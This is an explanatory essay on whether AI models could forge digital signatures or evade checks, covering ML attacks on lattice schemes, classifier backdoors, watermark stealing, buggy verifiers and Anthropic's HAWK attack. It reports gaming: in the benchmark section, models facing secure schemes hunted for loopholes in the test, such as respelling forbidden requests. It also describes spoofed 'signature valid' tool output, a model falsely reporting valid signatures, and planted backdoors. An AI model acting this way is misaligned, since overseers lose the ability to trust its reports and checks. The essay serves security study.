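Trained networks have had some success against weakened ciphers. In 2019, Aron Gohr attacked Speck, a cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. He encrypted pairs of messages that differed in a fixed way and trained a network to distinguish the resulting pairs of ciphertexts from random data. This helped him recover keys from a version with 11 rounds instead of the full 22, using roughly 2^38 operations. The network had found a statistical trace that 11 rounds don't completely remove, and each further round makes such traces fainter.

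A later series of attacks, called SALSA, is more relevant to signatures. It targets learning with errors, a problem behind several schemes designed to resist quantum computers. One of these schemes is CRYSTALS-Dilithium, a signature algorithm that NIST selected in 2022 and later standardised as ML-DSA.

In a toy version of the problem, the secret is a list of four numbers, (1, 0, 0, 1), and all arithmetic is modulo 16. The key holder picks a random list, (5, 11, 2, 14), multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the secret, and adds the results to get 5 + 14 = 19, which is 3 modulo 16. She then adds a small random error, say 1, and publishes the list with the answer, 4. An attacker has to find the secret from many such pairs. Without the errors, he could solve the equations with school algebra.

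SALSA trains a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the answer from the list. If it succeeds, the attacker can work out the secret by altering a list slightly and seeing how the prediction changes. Adding 8 to the first number in the toy list changes the sum from 3 to 11, so the first secret entry must be 1. Adding 8 to the second number leaves the sum at 3, so that entry is 0. The attacker can make his training data from the public key, so he doesn't need signatures or the results of any checks.

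Predicting the answer is hard because the sum wraps around the modulus. Takhanov (2025) calculated in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* that the variance of the gradient is around 10^−800 for the sizes used in practice, if the published lists are uniformly random. The bound is much weaker when the lists contain only small numbers. This helps explain why the later SALSA attacks start with lattice reduction, a conventional technique that combines many published pairs into new ones with mostly smaller numbers but larger errors. The network trains only on the new pairs.

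The first SALSA attack, in 2022, recovered secrets with only three non-zero entries, which an exhaustive search could also have found. Its successors PICANTE and VERDE recovered longer and denser secrets. The latest version, *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), shows the network the same examples many times. *NoMod* (Bassotto, Franch and colleagues, 2025) replaced the transformer with a much simpler method, which fits a linear rule and treats the wrapped-around sums as outliers, and tested it on keys like those of CRYSTALS-Kyber, an encryption scheme related to Dilithium.

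The table compares these results with a private key for ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the signature standard. A larger modulus generally makes these attacks easier, and a secret with more non-zero entries makes them harder.

| Attack | Entries in the secret | Modulus (approx.) | Most non-zero entries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA (2022) | 128 | 2^8 | 3 |
| PICANTE (2023) | 350 | 2^32 | 60 |
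| VERDE (2023) | 512 | 2^41 | 63 |
| Bassotto and colleagues, Kyber-type key | 512 | 2^12 | 6 |
| Alfarano and colleagues, small modulus | 256 | 2^12 | 14 |
| Alfarano and colleagues, large modulus | 512 | 2^41 | 75 |
| For comparison: ML-DSA-44 private key | 1,024 | 2^23 | none (about 820 are non-zero) |

The progress since 2022 is real, since finding the secret with 75 non-zero entries by brute force would take about 10^91 attempts. However, the models that set this record were trained on artificial data that imitated the output of lattice reduction. With data from actual lattice reduction, the best result at this size was 70 non-zero entries. Alfarano and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of data overall, so the lower result may only reflect that they had less data from actual lattice reduction.

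It's also unclear how much the networks contribute. The Cool and Cruel attack had already recovered 60 non-zero entries at the same size without training a neural network. It searches through the hard part of the secret and estimates the rest statistically. *TAPAS* (2025), a collection of test data for such attacks, still counts it as an AI attack. Larger networks may not help much. Alfarano and colleagues tried models with up to 12 layers instead of 4 on three secrets, and the number of guesses needed didn't fall.

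All the large secrets in the table are sparse, meaning most of their entries are zero. Designers of some encryption systems consider sparse secrets because they make computation faster, but ML-DSA doesn't use them. When Bassotto and colleagues attacked Kyber-type keys with secrets of normal density, they succeeded only up to about 100 to 120 entries. At 512 entries, the size of the smallest real Kyber key, they recovered secrets with six non-zero entries, while a real key has about 350.

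### A signature check inside a network's weights

A network could also contain the check in its own weights instead of relying on a separate program. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, if one-way functions exist, even close study of those weights need not enable anyone to produce signatures.

The theorem concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. The worry behind it was that a dishonest company could train a classifier for a client and hide a signature check in it. The altered network gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature, which lets the company control the answer.

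Someone who has all the weights can run the network on any input. They may also notice the check and read the public key from it, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that either is hidden. But without the private key, they can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered network and the original give different answers, because that input would have to contain a valid signature. Seeing existing signed inputs doesn't help them make a new one.

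Aleksander Mądry, a machine learning researcher at MIT, said in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that the proof gives a firm basis to intuitions the field already had. The result is what one would expect, since the check doesn't need the private key. The same applies to a language model that somehow learned to check signatures in its weights, unless it had also seen the private key.

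### Training on samples and reasoning about the scheme

In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) distinguishes two ways of using AI to break codes. In "ML cryptanalysis", researchers train a network directly on samples such as messages, ciphertexts and keys, then use it to recover a key or tell real data from random data. His examples are Gohr's attack and SALSA. In "AI cryptanalysis", a language model analyses the algorithm itself and helps find and program an attack.

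The failures of gradient training and the limits that SALSA has reached are evidence only about ML cryptanalysis. Gradient training struggles to learn even whether a discrete logarithm modulo p is odd, but a language model trained on textbooks can apply Euclid's algorithm and compute the whole logarithm. Results like Kearns and Valiant's cover both approaches because they apply to every efficient program, but they assume that the underlying problem is hard. A model that reasons about a scheme could find that this assumption is false. Saarinen's example of AI cryptanalysis is Anthropic's attack on Hawk, which exploited a hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematics.

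## Which kinds of check can be turned into forgery?

The attack on Hawk needed new mathematics. Some other checks are far easier to turn into forgery, because anyone who can run them already has what they need to forge.

### Checks that use a shared secret

The developer could protect conversation records without digital signatures. The usual alternative is a message authentication code, a short tag that software computes from a message and a secret key. The most common kind, HMAC, uses a hash function H:

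HMAC(K, m) = H( (K ⊕ outer pattern) ‖ H( (K ⊕ inner pattern) ‖ m ) )

Here K is the secret key, m is the message, ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ combines the key bit by bit with a fixed public pattern. The program hashes the key and the message together, then hashes the result with the key again. The second hash is needed because, with many common hash functions, anyone who saw a single hash of the key followed by the message could continue the calculation and get a valid tag for a longer message.

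With the hash function SHA-256 and the key "key", the HMAC tag for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins f7bc83f4. A program checks the tag by recomputing it from the message and the key and comparing the two tags. It could forge a tag for another sentence by running the same calculation on that sentence. A model that had the key and a tool for computing HMAC could therefore produce valid tags for false records with no training or code-breaking.

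The risk of forgery depends on whether the model holds the key or only sends records to a service that does. A model that uses the service learns only whether each tag is valid, and a random 256-bit tag passes with probability 2^−256. But if the service stops comparing at the first wrong byte, its response time also reveals how many leading bytes were right, which gives the forger feedback on partly correct tags that a signature check doesn't give. Finding a 32-byte tag would then take at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses, provided the forger could measure the timing precisely enough. The standard fix is to compare every byte before answering.

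Shared secrets seem to protect some AI records already. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green examined the blocks of hidden reasoning that Claude's interface sends to applications. Each block has a field called "signature", but his tests suggested that it contains no digital signature. The blocks appear to hold encrypted data that Anthropic authenticates with a secret key. Blocks from one account also worked in another, so Anthropic probably uses a single key for all accounts. A shared secret works here because Anthropic makes and checks the blocks itself. As long as the key stays on its servers and out of the model's text, neither the application nor the model can make a valid block.

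### Secret strings for sincere messages

Some researchers want AI companies to be able to show a model that a message is sincere. For example, a company might offer a model something it wants, such as computing time, in return for evidence that the model's goals differ from the company's. The model would have good reason to doubt the offer, since researchers routinely test models on made-up scenarios.

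Lukas Finnveden proposed an "honesty string" in *Being honest with AIs*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. An AI company would pick a string and promise always to be honest with a model when the string appears in text the company gives it. The company would publicly announce the string so that models learn about it from their training data, and its software would by default filter the string out of users' inputs.

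A marker string is weaker than an HMAC tag, which is valid for one message only. The string is the same for every message, so anyone who has seen it can attach it to a false message. A model that can recognise the string can normally write it too, so the protection comes entirely from the filter.

*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, develops the idea further by putting a pair of tags around each sincere statement. The AI company trains its models to tell the real tags from close copies, such as those with different capitals or spacing. It also filters the tags out of users' messages and the output of internal tools, and logs every authorised use. If a model writes the tags into a file to mislead another model, the filter should remove them when the second model opens the file with one of these tools.

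Forethought also suggests giving the tag its own token. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes. The company could then filter out that token, and its software could also stop the model from writing it. The model could then recognise a marker that it couldn't produce, but only because software outside the model would be blocking it.

The draft leaves open whether to publish the tags. Publishing them gives a model more evidence that the policy is real, but it also helps users who have found a way around the filter and want to lie to the model. In a footnote, Forethought describes a compromise in which the company keeps the string secret and publishes its hash. A model could check the string against the hash but couldn't work out the string from the hash. The hash resembles a single value in Lamport's public key and has the same drawback, because once the company has used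 the string in a conversation, everyone who has read that conversation knows it.

Neither proposal relies on a public key, though Finnveden considers using one. The model would know the public key, and only a few people would hold the private key. He knows of no scheme that a language model could check within a forward pass, the run of the network that produces the next token. The model would therefore need an external tool, which someone could tamper with. He guesses that protecting the tool would be about as easy as filtering the string. Forethought sees the same problem with checking a hash, because the company itself could fake the tool's answer.

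Finnveden's comparison seems fair for his purpose, which is to convince a model that people are telling it the truth, but it doesn't settle the developer's question. If the filter failed, a model that knew the honesty string could write false messages with it, whereas a model that knew only a public key still couldn't sign them.

### Imitating a watermark

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company builds into its model's text so that a detector can later recognise it. Detectors measure resemblance, as handwriting checks do, so an AI can learn to fool them by studying examples.

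In the best-known design, called KGW, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours the green ones. The detector uses the same key to count the green tokens in a text. If L is the text's length in tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary, the detector calculates

z = (number of green tokens − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ)).

A high z means the text has more green tokens than chance would explain. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green, the text has 200 tokens, and the detector requires a z of at least 4. Ordinary text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a text with 129 green tokens passes.

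Anyone who holds the detector's key can forge the watermark, because the key shows which tokens are green. A forger without the key doesn't need to know every token's colour, since getting 65% of the tokens right is enough. Someone who can use the detector could even try ordinary texts until one passes, because about one in 40,000 texts of this length reaches 129 green tokens by chance.

In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed how to learn the colours from examples. They sent prompts to a watermarked model and counted how often each token followed particular others. They then compared these counts with those from an ordinary model given the same prompts. Suppose "river" follows "beside the old" in 6% of the watermarked cases but only 2% of the ordinary ones. The watermark probably favours "river" in that position, so "river" gets a high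 score. Another model then wrote the forged text, with high-scoring tokens made more likely.

The queries cost less than $50 at January 2024 prices. Over 80% of the resulting texts passed as watermarked, even under a variant of KGW that earlier work had considered safe. The main tests assumed that the attacker couldn't use the detector, so forgery didn't require the ability to check. The attacker could learn from samples alone, because every watermarked sentence reveals a little about the secret division into green and red.

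Watermark designers can make imitation harder by making the colours depend on more of the preceding tokens, because the forger then needs samples for many more contexts. But Jovanović and colleagues explain that this also tends to make the watermark easier to remove, since changing one token affects the colours of several others. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) proposes a design meant to resist both removal and imitation, and reports that imitations of it reach lower z-scores than imitations of KGW. This improvement was measured against known attacks, and a better attack could undo it.

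A model can also pick up a watermark through ordinary training. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on just under 10,000 texts from a watermarked model. The texts didn't label which tokens were green, but the small models' output came to show a pattern similar to the watermark. To isolate this pattern, An and colleagues compared each small model's token scores before and after training, averaging over many contexts to cancel out changes related to subject matter. They then added the difference to the scores of a model without a watermark as it generated text. They report that the resulting text fooled detectors, and that the method also works on watermarks that don't use a green list.

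The first step of that experiment matters most here because companies often train one model on another's output, so a model could learn to write someone else's watermark without anyone intending it. This is forgery learned from examples, which is what the developer feared would happen with signatures.

### Watermarks with a public key

Most watermark designs guarantee soundness, which means that someone who acts independently of the keys will almost never write a text that passes. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) explains that this protects people who write their own text but doesn't rule out imitation by a forger who has studied watermarked samples or tried out texts on the detector.

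Lin and colleagues therefore adapt the unforgeability game to watermarks. The attacker asks for watermarked text instead of signatures, and it wins if it produces a text that passes but is far from everything it received. In the signature game, being different is enough. The watermark game requires more because a watermark has to survive light editing, so the detector must accept some texts that the model never wrote in exactly that form.

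Their scheme combines an ordinary signature scheme with a property-preserving hash. Unlike an ordinary hash, this kind lets a checker tell whether two texts differ in only a few places. The watermarked text carries the hidden data that the checker needs. Anyone with the public key can check a text, but this doesn't help them watermark a new one.

The guarantee covers substitutions, where an editor replaces parts of the text, but not insertions or deletions. Even a permitted edit can do harm, since a long record could still pass after someone replaces "approved" with "rejected" and leaves the rest unchanged. Lin and colleagues accept that closeness to the original may not alone justify attributing a text to the model. Their detector can also recover the original passage, so a reader can see what changed. An ordinary signature, which allows no edits, would suit the developer's records better.

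*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) describes another unforgeable watermark for a simplified language model. It uses an error-correcting code to hide an ordinary signature in the text. The code can repair some edits, but any change to the signed part of the text invalidates the signature, so the watermark survives less editing than it would with the code alone.

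### Faults in checking programs

A proof of unforgeability applies to the verification algorithm as its designers specified it. A buggy program runs a different algorithm, which may accept signatures the specified one would reject. Reading the program's code can then help a forger.

Java had a fault of this kind until Oracle, which maintains it, released a fix in April 2022. To check an ECDSA signature, a program puts the signature's two numbers, r and s, into an equation with the message's hash and the public key, and accepts the signature if both sides are equal. If r and s are both zero, both sides come out as zero whatever the message and the key. A correct program therefore rejects zeros first, but Java versions 15 and above left out this step, so they accepted an all-zero signature for every message under every public key. Schneier's blog archive *Entries Tagged "forgery"* quotes Madden,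 who compared such a signature to a blank ID card.

Forge, a cryptography library for JavaScript, had a fault in its RSA check until version 1.4.0. Before signing, RSA software places the hash in a padded block as long as N. The block contains filler bytes followed by a small structure with exactly two fields, one naming the hash function and one holding the hash. According to GitHub's *Forge has signature forgery in RSA-PKCS due to ASN.1 extra field* (2026), Forge accepted blocks with an extra field of arbitrary data in the structure, and it didn't enforce the minimum of eight filler bytes.

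This made forgery possible under keys with the public exponent 3. With that exponent, the check only cubes the signature, so a forger who can fill much of the block with arbitrary data can find a number that passes by ordinary arithmetic. He doesn't have to factor N, so a longer key doesn't help prevent the forgery. The demonstration used a 4096-bit key, twice the recommended minimum. The suggested fix makes Forge require exactly two fields and at least eight filler bytes. GitHub credits the discovery to three members of a research project at UC Berkeley, and notes that an earlier fault, from 2022, had let similar data through outside the structure.

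AI models have also started to find faults in cryptographic software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries. It attributes these to programmers' mistakes in implementing the algorithms, whereas the model later found flaws in algorithms themselves. Anthropic describes the mistakes as ways to break encryption, so they may not include faults in signature checks. Still, finding a missing test for zero takes the same skill of comparing a program with its specification.

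Running a faulty check gives a model little advantage over people, since anyone can read the code of an open-source library. But the earlier argument that every guess fails doesn't hold for a faulty check. Zero is one of the first values a programmer would try when testing a check, even though a blind guess is no more likely to be all zeros than any other string. A model that tried zero against the faulty Java program would pass, and training that rewarded passing checks would then reinforce the trick.

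The developer can reduce this risk by installing updates and using two independent checkers. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, rejected the forged signature that Forge accepted. If the developer's software had required both libraries to accept a record, the forgery would have failed.

### Deceptions that need no forgery

An attacker who can replace the public key with his own doesn't have to forge anything, so a model shouldn't take the key from text that other people can edit.

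Marker strings have the same weakness. Finnveden points out that filtering out the real honesty string doesn't stop someone from convincing a model that the company uses a different one. He proposes training the model to remember the real string and distrust any other. A developer could likewise build the public key into the checking program, so that nothing the model reads can change it.

People usually guard against a swapped key by having someone trustworthy sign a statement of whose key it is. In 2020, researchers defeated this protection in PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email, by exploiting the old hash function SHA-1. As *Entries Tagged "forgery"* describes, they made two keys whose identity certificates had the same hash. One certificate correctly named Bob, and the other named Alice. If someone vouched for Bob's key by signing his certificate, the signature was equally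 valid on the one naming Alice. The signature on that second certificate was a forgery, since nobody had agreed to sign it. Bob controlled both keys, so he could then sign documents in Alice's name without any further forgery. Making the two keys took two months on 900 graphics cards.

Faking the result of the check is simpler still. A language model receives a tool's answer as text, in the same input as the record. An attacker could end a false record with the line "signature valid", and the model might mistake this for the tool's answer. An attacker who controls the tool can make it return the same words without checking anything.

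Ordinary software can also show unchecked data as genuine. In 2022, a security researcher found that the digital driver's licence app in New South Wales, Australia, never compared the licence on the phone with the government's records. Anyone who edited the stored data could display the altered licence in the official app. The app encrypted the data, but with a four-digit PIN, which a program can find by trying all 10,000 combinations.

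If the developer relies on the model to report whether signatures are valid, the model can also get any false record accepted by reporting that its signature is valid, whether by mistake or on purpose. It would need neither the private key nor a weakness in the signature scheme. The developer can prevent this by having ordinary software check the signatures and reject bad records before the model sees them.

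### Who can forge under each kind of check

| Kind of check | What the checker knows | Can the checker forge? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature, correct program | Public key | No, if the scheme is unforgeable |
| HMAC, checker holds the key | Secret key | Yes, for any message |
| HMAC, through a checking service | Whether each tag is valid | No, if the service doesn't leak partial matches |
| Marker string | The string | Yes, unless outside software blocks it |
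| Secret string with a published hash | The hash, and the string after its first use | Only after the first use |
| KGW watermark | Secret key | Yes; outsiders can also imitate it from samples |
| Watermark by Lin and colleagues | Public key | No, but small edits to genuine text still pass |
| Digital signature, faulty program | Public key and the program's code | Yes, if the fault allows it; so can outsiders |
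| Line of text saying "signature valid" | Nothing about the signature | No forgery needed; anyone who can add text can write it |

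## Could an AI break the mathematics behind a signature scheme?

Anthropic's attack on HAWK exploited the scheme's design, so it works against every correct program that uses HAWK. How much such an attack matters depends on its target and how much computation it takes. It may break a candidate scheme that experts are still reviewing and nobody relies on yet. It may lower the security margin of a scheme in use, so that forging takes less computation than the designers expected but is still impractical. Or it may break a standard, so that people can forge signatures that others depend on.

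By 5 December 2026, AI models had helped drive one candidate out of NIST's selection process and had weakened the theory behind the ML-DSA standard without making it easier to attack. Nobody had published a practical attack on a signature standard at recommended key sizes, though US officials had mentioned discoveries without describing them.

### How HAWK hides a grid

HAWK was one of the signature schemes NIST was considering as additional standards that could resist quantum computers. Saarinen lists its advantages as fast signing and checking, short signatures of 555 bytes, and arithmetic that uses only whole numbers. NIST moved HAWK into the third round in May 2026 and asked for more analysis of the mathematical problem behind it, which was still fairly new.

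That problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, HAWK starts with a highly structured lattice and hides it through a transformation. An attacker has to recognise the original lattice after the transformation to break the scheme.

A toy version in two dimensions shows how this makes signatures possible. The private key is a pair of formulas that turn public coordinates x and y into positions on an ordinary square grid:

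u = 2x + 5y and v = x + 3y.

The holder publishes only the squared length u² + v², multiplied out as 5x² + 26xy + 34y². Anyone can use this formula to measure distances, but it doesn't show u and v separately.

To sign a record, the holder turns its hash into a target that lies between grid points, then finds a grid point close to it. Suppose the target is x = 0.5, y = 0.5. In her private coordinates this is u = 3.5, v = 2, which she rounds to u = 4, v = 2. Translated back, this point is x = 2, y = 0, which is the signature. The checker subtracts the target from the signature, leaving 1.5 and −0.5, and puts these into the public formula. This gives 11.25 − 19.5 + 8.5 = 0.25, which is small enough to pass.

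A forger who rounds the public coordinates instead might choose x = 1, y = 0, but the formula then gives 3.25 and the check fails. (Real HAWK also adds randomness to the rounding, because otherwise the signatures would gradually reveal the private coordinates.)

The forger could instead look for grid points at distance 1 from the origin. In the toy lattice, these include (3, −1) and (−5, 2). They are single steps along the two axes of the square grid, and the forger can work out the private key from them with school algebra. Cryptographers call this finding a shortest vector. It's easy in two dimensions, but the smaller of HAWK's two proposed versions uses 1,024, and the best known methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

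### The symmetry that Mythos Preview found

A square grid looks the same after a reflection in one of its axes. In the toy example, the reflection that keeps u and reverses v turns the public coordinates (x, y) into (11x + 30y, −4x − 11y). This formula leaves (3, −1) unchanged and turns (−5, 2) into (5, −2). Anyone who knows the formula can therefore find the two axes and, from them, the private key.

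HAWK's lattice has some obvious symmetries that don't help an attacker. According to Anthropic, earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a less obvious one would make an attack possible, but they hadn't settled whether an attacker could do so. Mythos Preview showed how to find one. Saarinen explains that it combined two well-known symmetries of the number system HAWK uses, so that the less obvious symmetry appears as a shortest vector in a second lattice that anyone can compute from the public key.

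This search is much easier than the original problem. For a version of HAWK with size n, the attacker now needs to find shortest vectors in only n/2 + 1 dimensions, which is 129 for HAWK-256, a small version that serves as a challenge for attackers. Anthropic estimates that recovering a HAWK-256 key takes 2^38 operations, compared with an earlier estimate of 2^64. At a billion operations per second, 2^64 operations would take about 585 years and 2^38 would take less than five minutes.

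Anthropic gives no such figures for the two sizes meant for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, but says that larger keys remain impractical to attack. A common rule of thumb is that finding a shortest vector in d dimensions takes about 2^(0.292d) operations. This gives 2^38 for HAWK-256, which matches Anthropic's figure, about 2^75 for HAWK-512, and about 2^150 for HAWK-1024. These estimates are rough because the rule leaves out the memory required and the number of times the attack has to repeat the search. Still, the designers had aimed for roughly the strength of 128-bit and 256-bit AES keys, so both sizes fell far short of their targets.

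The attack broke only the challenge version of HAWK and reduced the security margin of the other two. HAWK's designers could have restored the margin by doubling the key size, but this would have removed most of the scheme's advantages over its competitors. They withdrew the scheme on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

### How the model worked

Anthropic's researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The researcher set up several copies of the model to work together and gave them access to published research and mathematical software. The human advice was mostly about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. Finding,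 developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside users.

According to Anthropic, the model found the attack by reading the literature, reasoning about the mathematics and running experiments, and checking signatures played no part. The model then wrote a program to run the attack from start to finish and confirm that it recovered keys.

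That confirmation saved the researchers a lot of work. Anthropic's other main result from July was an attack on a version of the cipher AES with 7 rounds instead of 10. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it needs 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can run it. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was correct. A break of a signature scheme is easier to prove, because the model can forge a signature that passes the check.

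### How much of the attack was new?

Anthropic presents the result as the discovery of a flaw that had survived two years of expert review, but the experts closest to HAWK describe it as the last step of work that was well under way. Daan van Gent, who had been developing an attack with Ludo Pulles, told Leiden University that only one modest step had been missing. Saarinen says HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients. Léo Ducas, one of those designers, counted three or four earlier attacks that came very close, and said a human reached similar results later the same week.

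Other researchers were more alarmed. Cong Ling, whose group had also been working on attacks against HAWK, wrote to NIST's public forum that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis. At a conference earlier in the year, the group had proposed a related way to reduce the number of dimensions. In June it had published a second attack, the "Guessing Game", which it conjectured would recover HAWK keys in polynomial time.

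The Guessing Game turned out to be wrong, and AI helped to show this too. Saarinen programmed the attack in two days with help from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. The program succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at size 8 and in none of 51 at size 16. The second result proves little by itself, since even at the size 8 success rate, 51 trials would usually produce no successes. But the experiments led Saarinen to discover a faulty assumption about how often one step would succeed, and Ling later acknowledged the error.

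These accounts are compatible because the model found a step that specialists had missed, but it was building on their earlier work. Ducas says the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, because the researcher already knows where to go. The HAWK result is therefore only weak evidence that a model could break RSA, where decades of work have not brought an attack within one step of completion. It does show that someone without specialist knowledge can now buy expert-level work on a scheme for about $100,000.

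### A broader test of code-breaking

The HAWK result is a single success that Anthropic chose to publish. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested models more systematically, on 191 tasks. Almost all the targets are real schemes, and most come from NIST's competitions. Three of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes three of the five models tested.

For each task, the model receives a scheme's source code and plays a security game, much like the unforgeability game, against a separate program that holds the secret keys. It must submit an attack program that wins without further help. The researchers run this program against new keys, so a lucky guess or an attack on one key doesn't count. In games that a coin toss would win half the time, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds. Each model gets two attempts at each task.

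People had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. The researchers generally knew of no attack fast enough to run against the other 142, so they also set tasks on weakened versions of these, with shorter keys or fewer rounds.

| Model | Schemes with known practical attacks (of 49) | Other schemes, broken at full strength or in a weakened version (of 142) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 |
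| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 |

Most of the successes in the last column were against weakened versions. Together, the models broke 14 of the 142 schemes at full strength, but only two of these had a flaw in their design, and neither is a signature scheme. Two others had gaps in their specifications. The remaining ten, including the signature schemes HiMQ-3 and pqNTRUSign, had bugs in the submitted code, and a correct program for either of those two would have withstood the attack.

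The scores in the first column have a different problem, which is that the models' training data may have included descriptions of the attacks. About 78% of each model's successes in that column exploited a flaw in the design, but Fluri and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the model discovered the flaw itself. They also tried giving the models the published attack, with mixed results. When given the paper on the signature scheme pqsigRM, the model tried a key recovery that required a lot of computation, and it missed a forgery requiring much less that it had found without the paper.

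AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, provides a better test of original work because an attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data reportedly ended. The model has to recover a secret from calculations that combine that secret with different public values. More public values give more equations, which makes the task easier. The simpler of the two published methods needs about 109 values. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, which the researchers added for this test, both succeeded with 25 by cancelling terms between pairs of equations. No model succeeded with 15, and none found the stronger published method.

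The AIMer result looks like real reasoning, since the models used a trick that made the simpler method work with fewer values. However, it doesn't show that they could forge AIMer signatures, because the task assumes the holder has reused one secret with many public values, which is a misuse of the scheme.

None of the models in the benchmark broke SIKE, an encryption scheme that human researchers had defeated with an attack that took an hour on a laptop. None could forge signatures in WalnutDSA, although a forgery method had been public since 2018. In most failures, the model identified the right weakness but ran out of time before it had a working program. More time or better programming skills might therefore have raised the scores, and the models released since July may already do better.

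When the models faced full-strength schemes that they judged secure, most of them spent the rest of their time looking for loopholes in the test. For example, they tried different spellings of forbidden requests, and GPT-5.5 ran hundreds of scripted sessions per attempt. The exception, Opus 4.8, built its own copy of the scheme, tested a real attack on it and acknowledged that it could not break the scheme. This suggests that a model trying to forge signatures might put more effort into getting around the checking software than into breaking the mathematics.

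### ML-DSA and the lattice papers of November

ML-DSA relies on learning with errors, the problem that the SALSA attacks target. To keep the public key small, it derives other lists of numbers from each random list. In a toy version, moving the last number of (5, 11, 2, 14) to the front and changing its sign gives (−14, 5, 11, 2). Repeating this step twice gives two more lists, so the key holder needs to publish only one list instead of four. In ML-DSA, each list has 256 numbers and replaces 256 lists.

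Cryptographers call lattices with such patterns structured, and have long worried that an attacker might exploit the pattern. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on the work of an unreleased Claude model. The most important one describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the method is faster than earlier ones only at sizes far beyond those in use.

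The difference comes from how fast the number of operations grows. If one attack takes 2^(n/4) operations and another takes n^(log₂ n), both take 2^64 at n = 256. At n = 512, the first takes 2^128 and the second only 2^81, and at n = 1,024 they take 2^256 and 2^100. Anthropic's algorithm scales like the second attack, while cryptographers had expected every attack to scale more like the first. But these simplified examples leave out the constants in the exponent, which are enormous in Anthropic's algorithm.

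The independent Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the standard, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far beyond practical reach.

The way ML-DSA scales also limits the damage. The new speed-up appears when the lists get longer, but the stronger versions of ML-DSA keep each list at 256 numbers and use more lists. The algorithm behind the speed-up needs steeply more computation as the number of lists rises.

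Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. It also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, where every list is independent, and the other three papers increased its confidence in these lattices. It told The Block that its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, though it still counts ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

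The mathematics may well be correct. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published its main claims in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify. But a verified proof doesn't necessarily establish what people claim about its consequences for security, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. Lean can confirm how the computation required for an attack grows with the size of the problem, but somebody still has to work out how much is required at the sizes people use.

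The main uncertainty is whether the attack will come to need much less computation. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects improvements soon, but doesn't know whether they will make real schemes easier to break. It still recommends moving from RSA and elliptic curves to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old schemes with far fewer resources. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the new algorithms don't break lattice cryptography.

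### A claimed shortcut for all of NP

A second line of attack started from a more general result that OpenAI published on 26 October 2026, a proof by its AI that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. OpenAI claims to have a method whose worst-case time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially.

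This matters for signatures because any check a program can perform quickly, including signature verification, can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem, and solving that problem would produce a signature that passes. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a machine check in Lean confirmed a slightly weaker result that would still refute the exponential time hypothesis. Ryan Williams of MIT and the two computer scientists who first proposed the hypothesis were organising an independent review. The claim falls well short of P = NP because the method still doesn't run in polynomial time.

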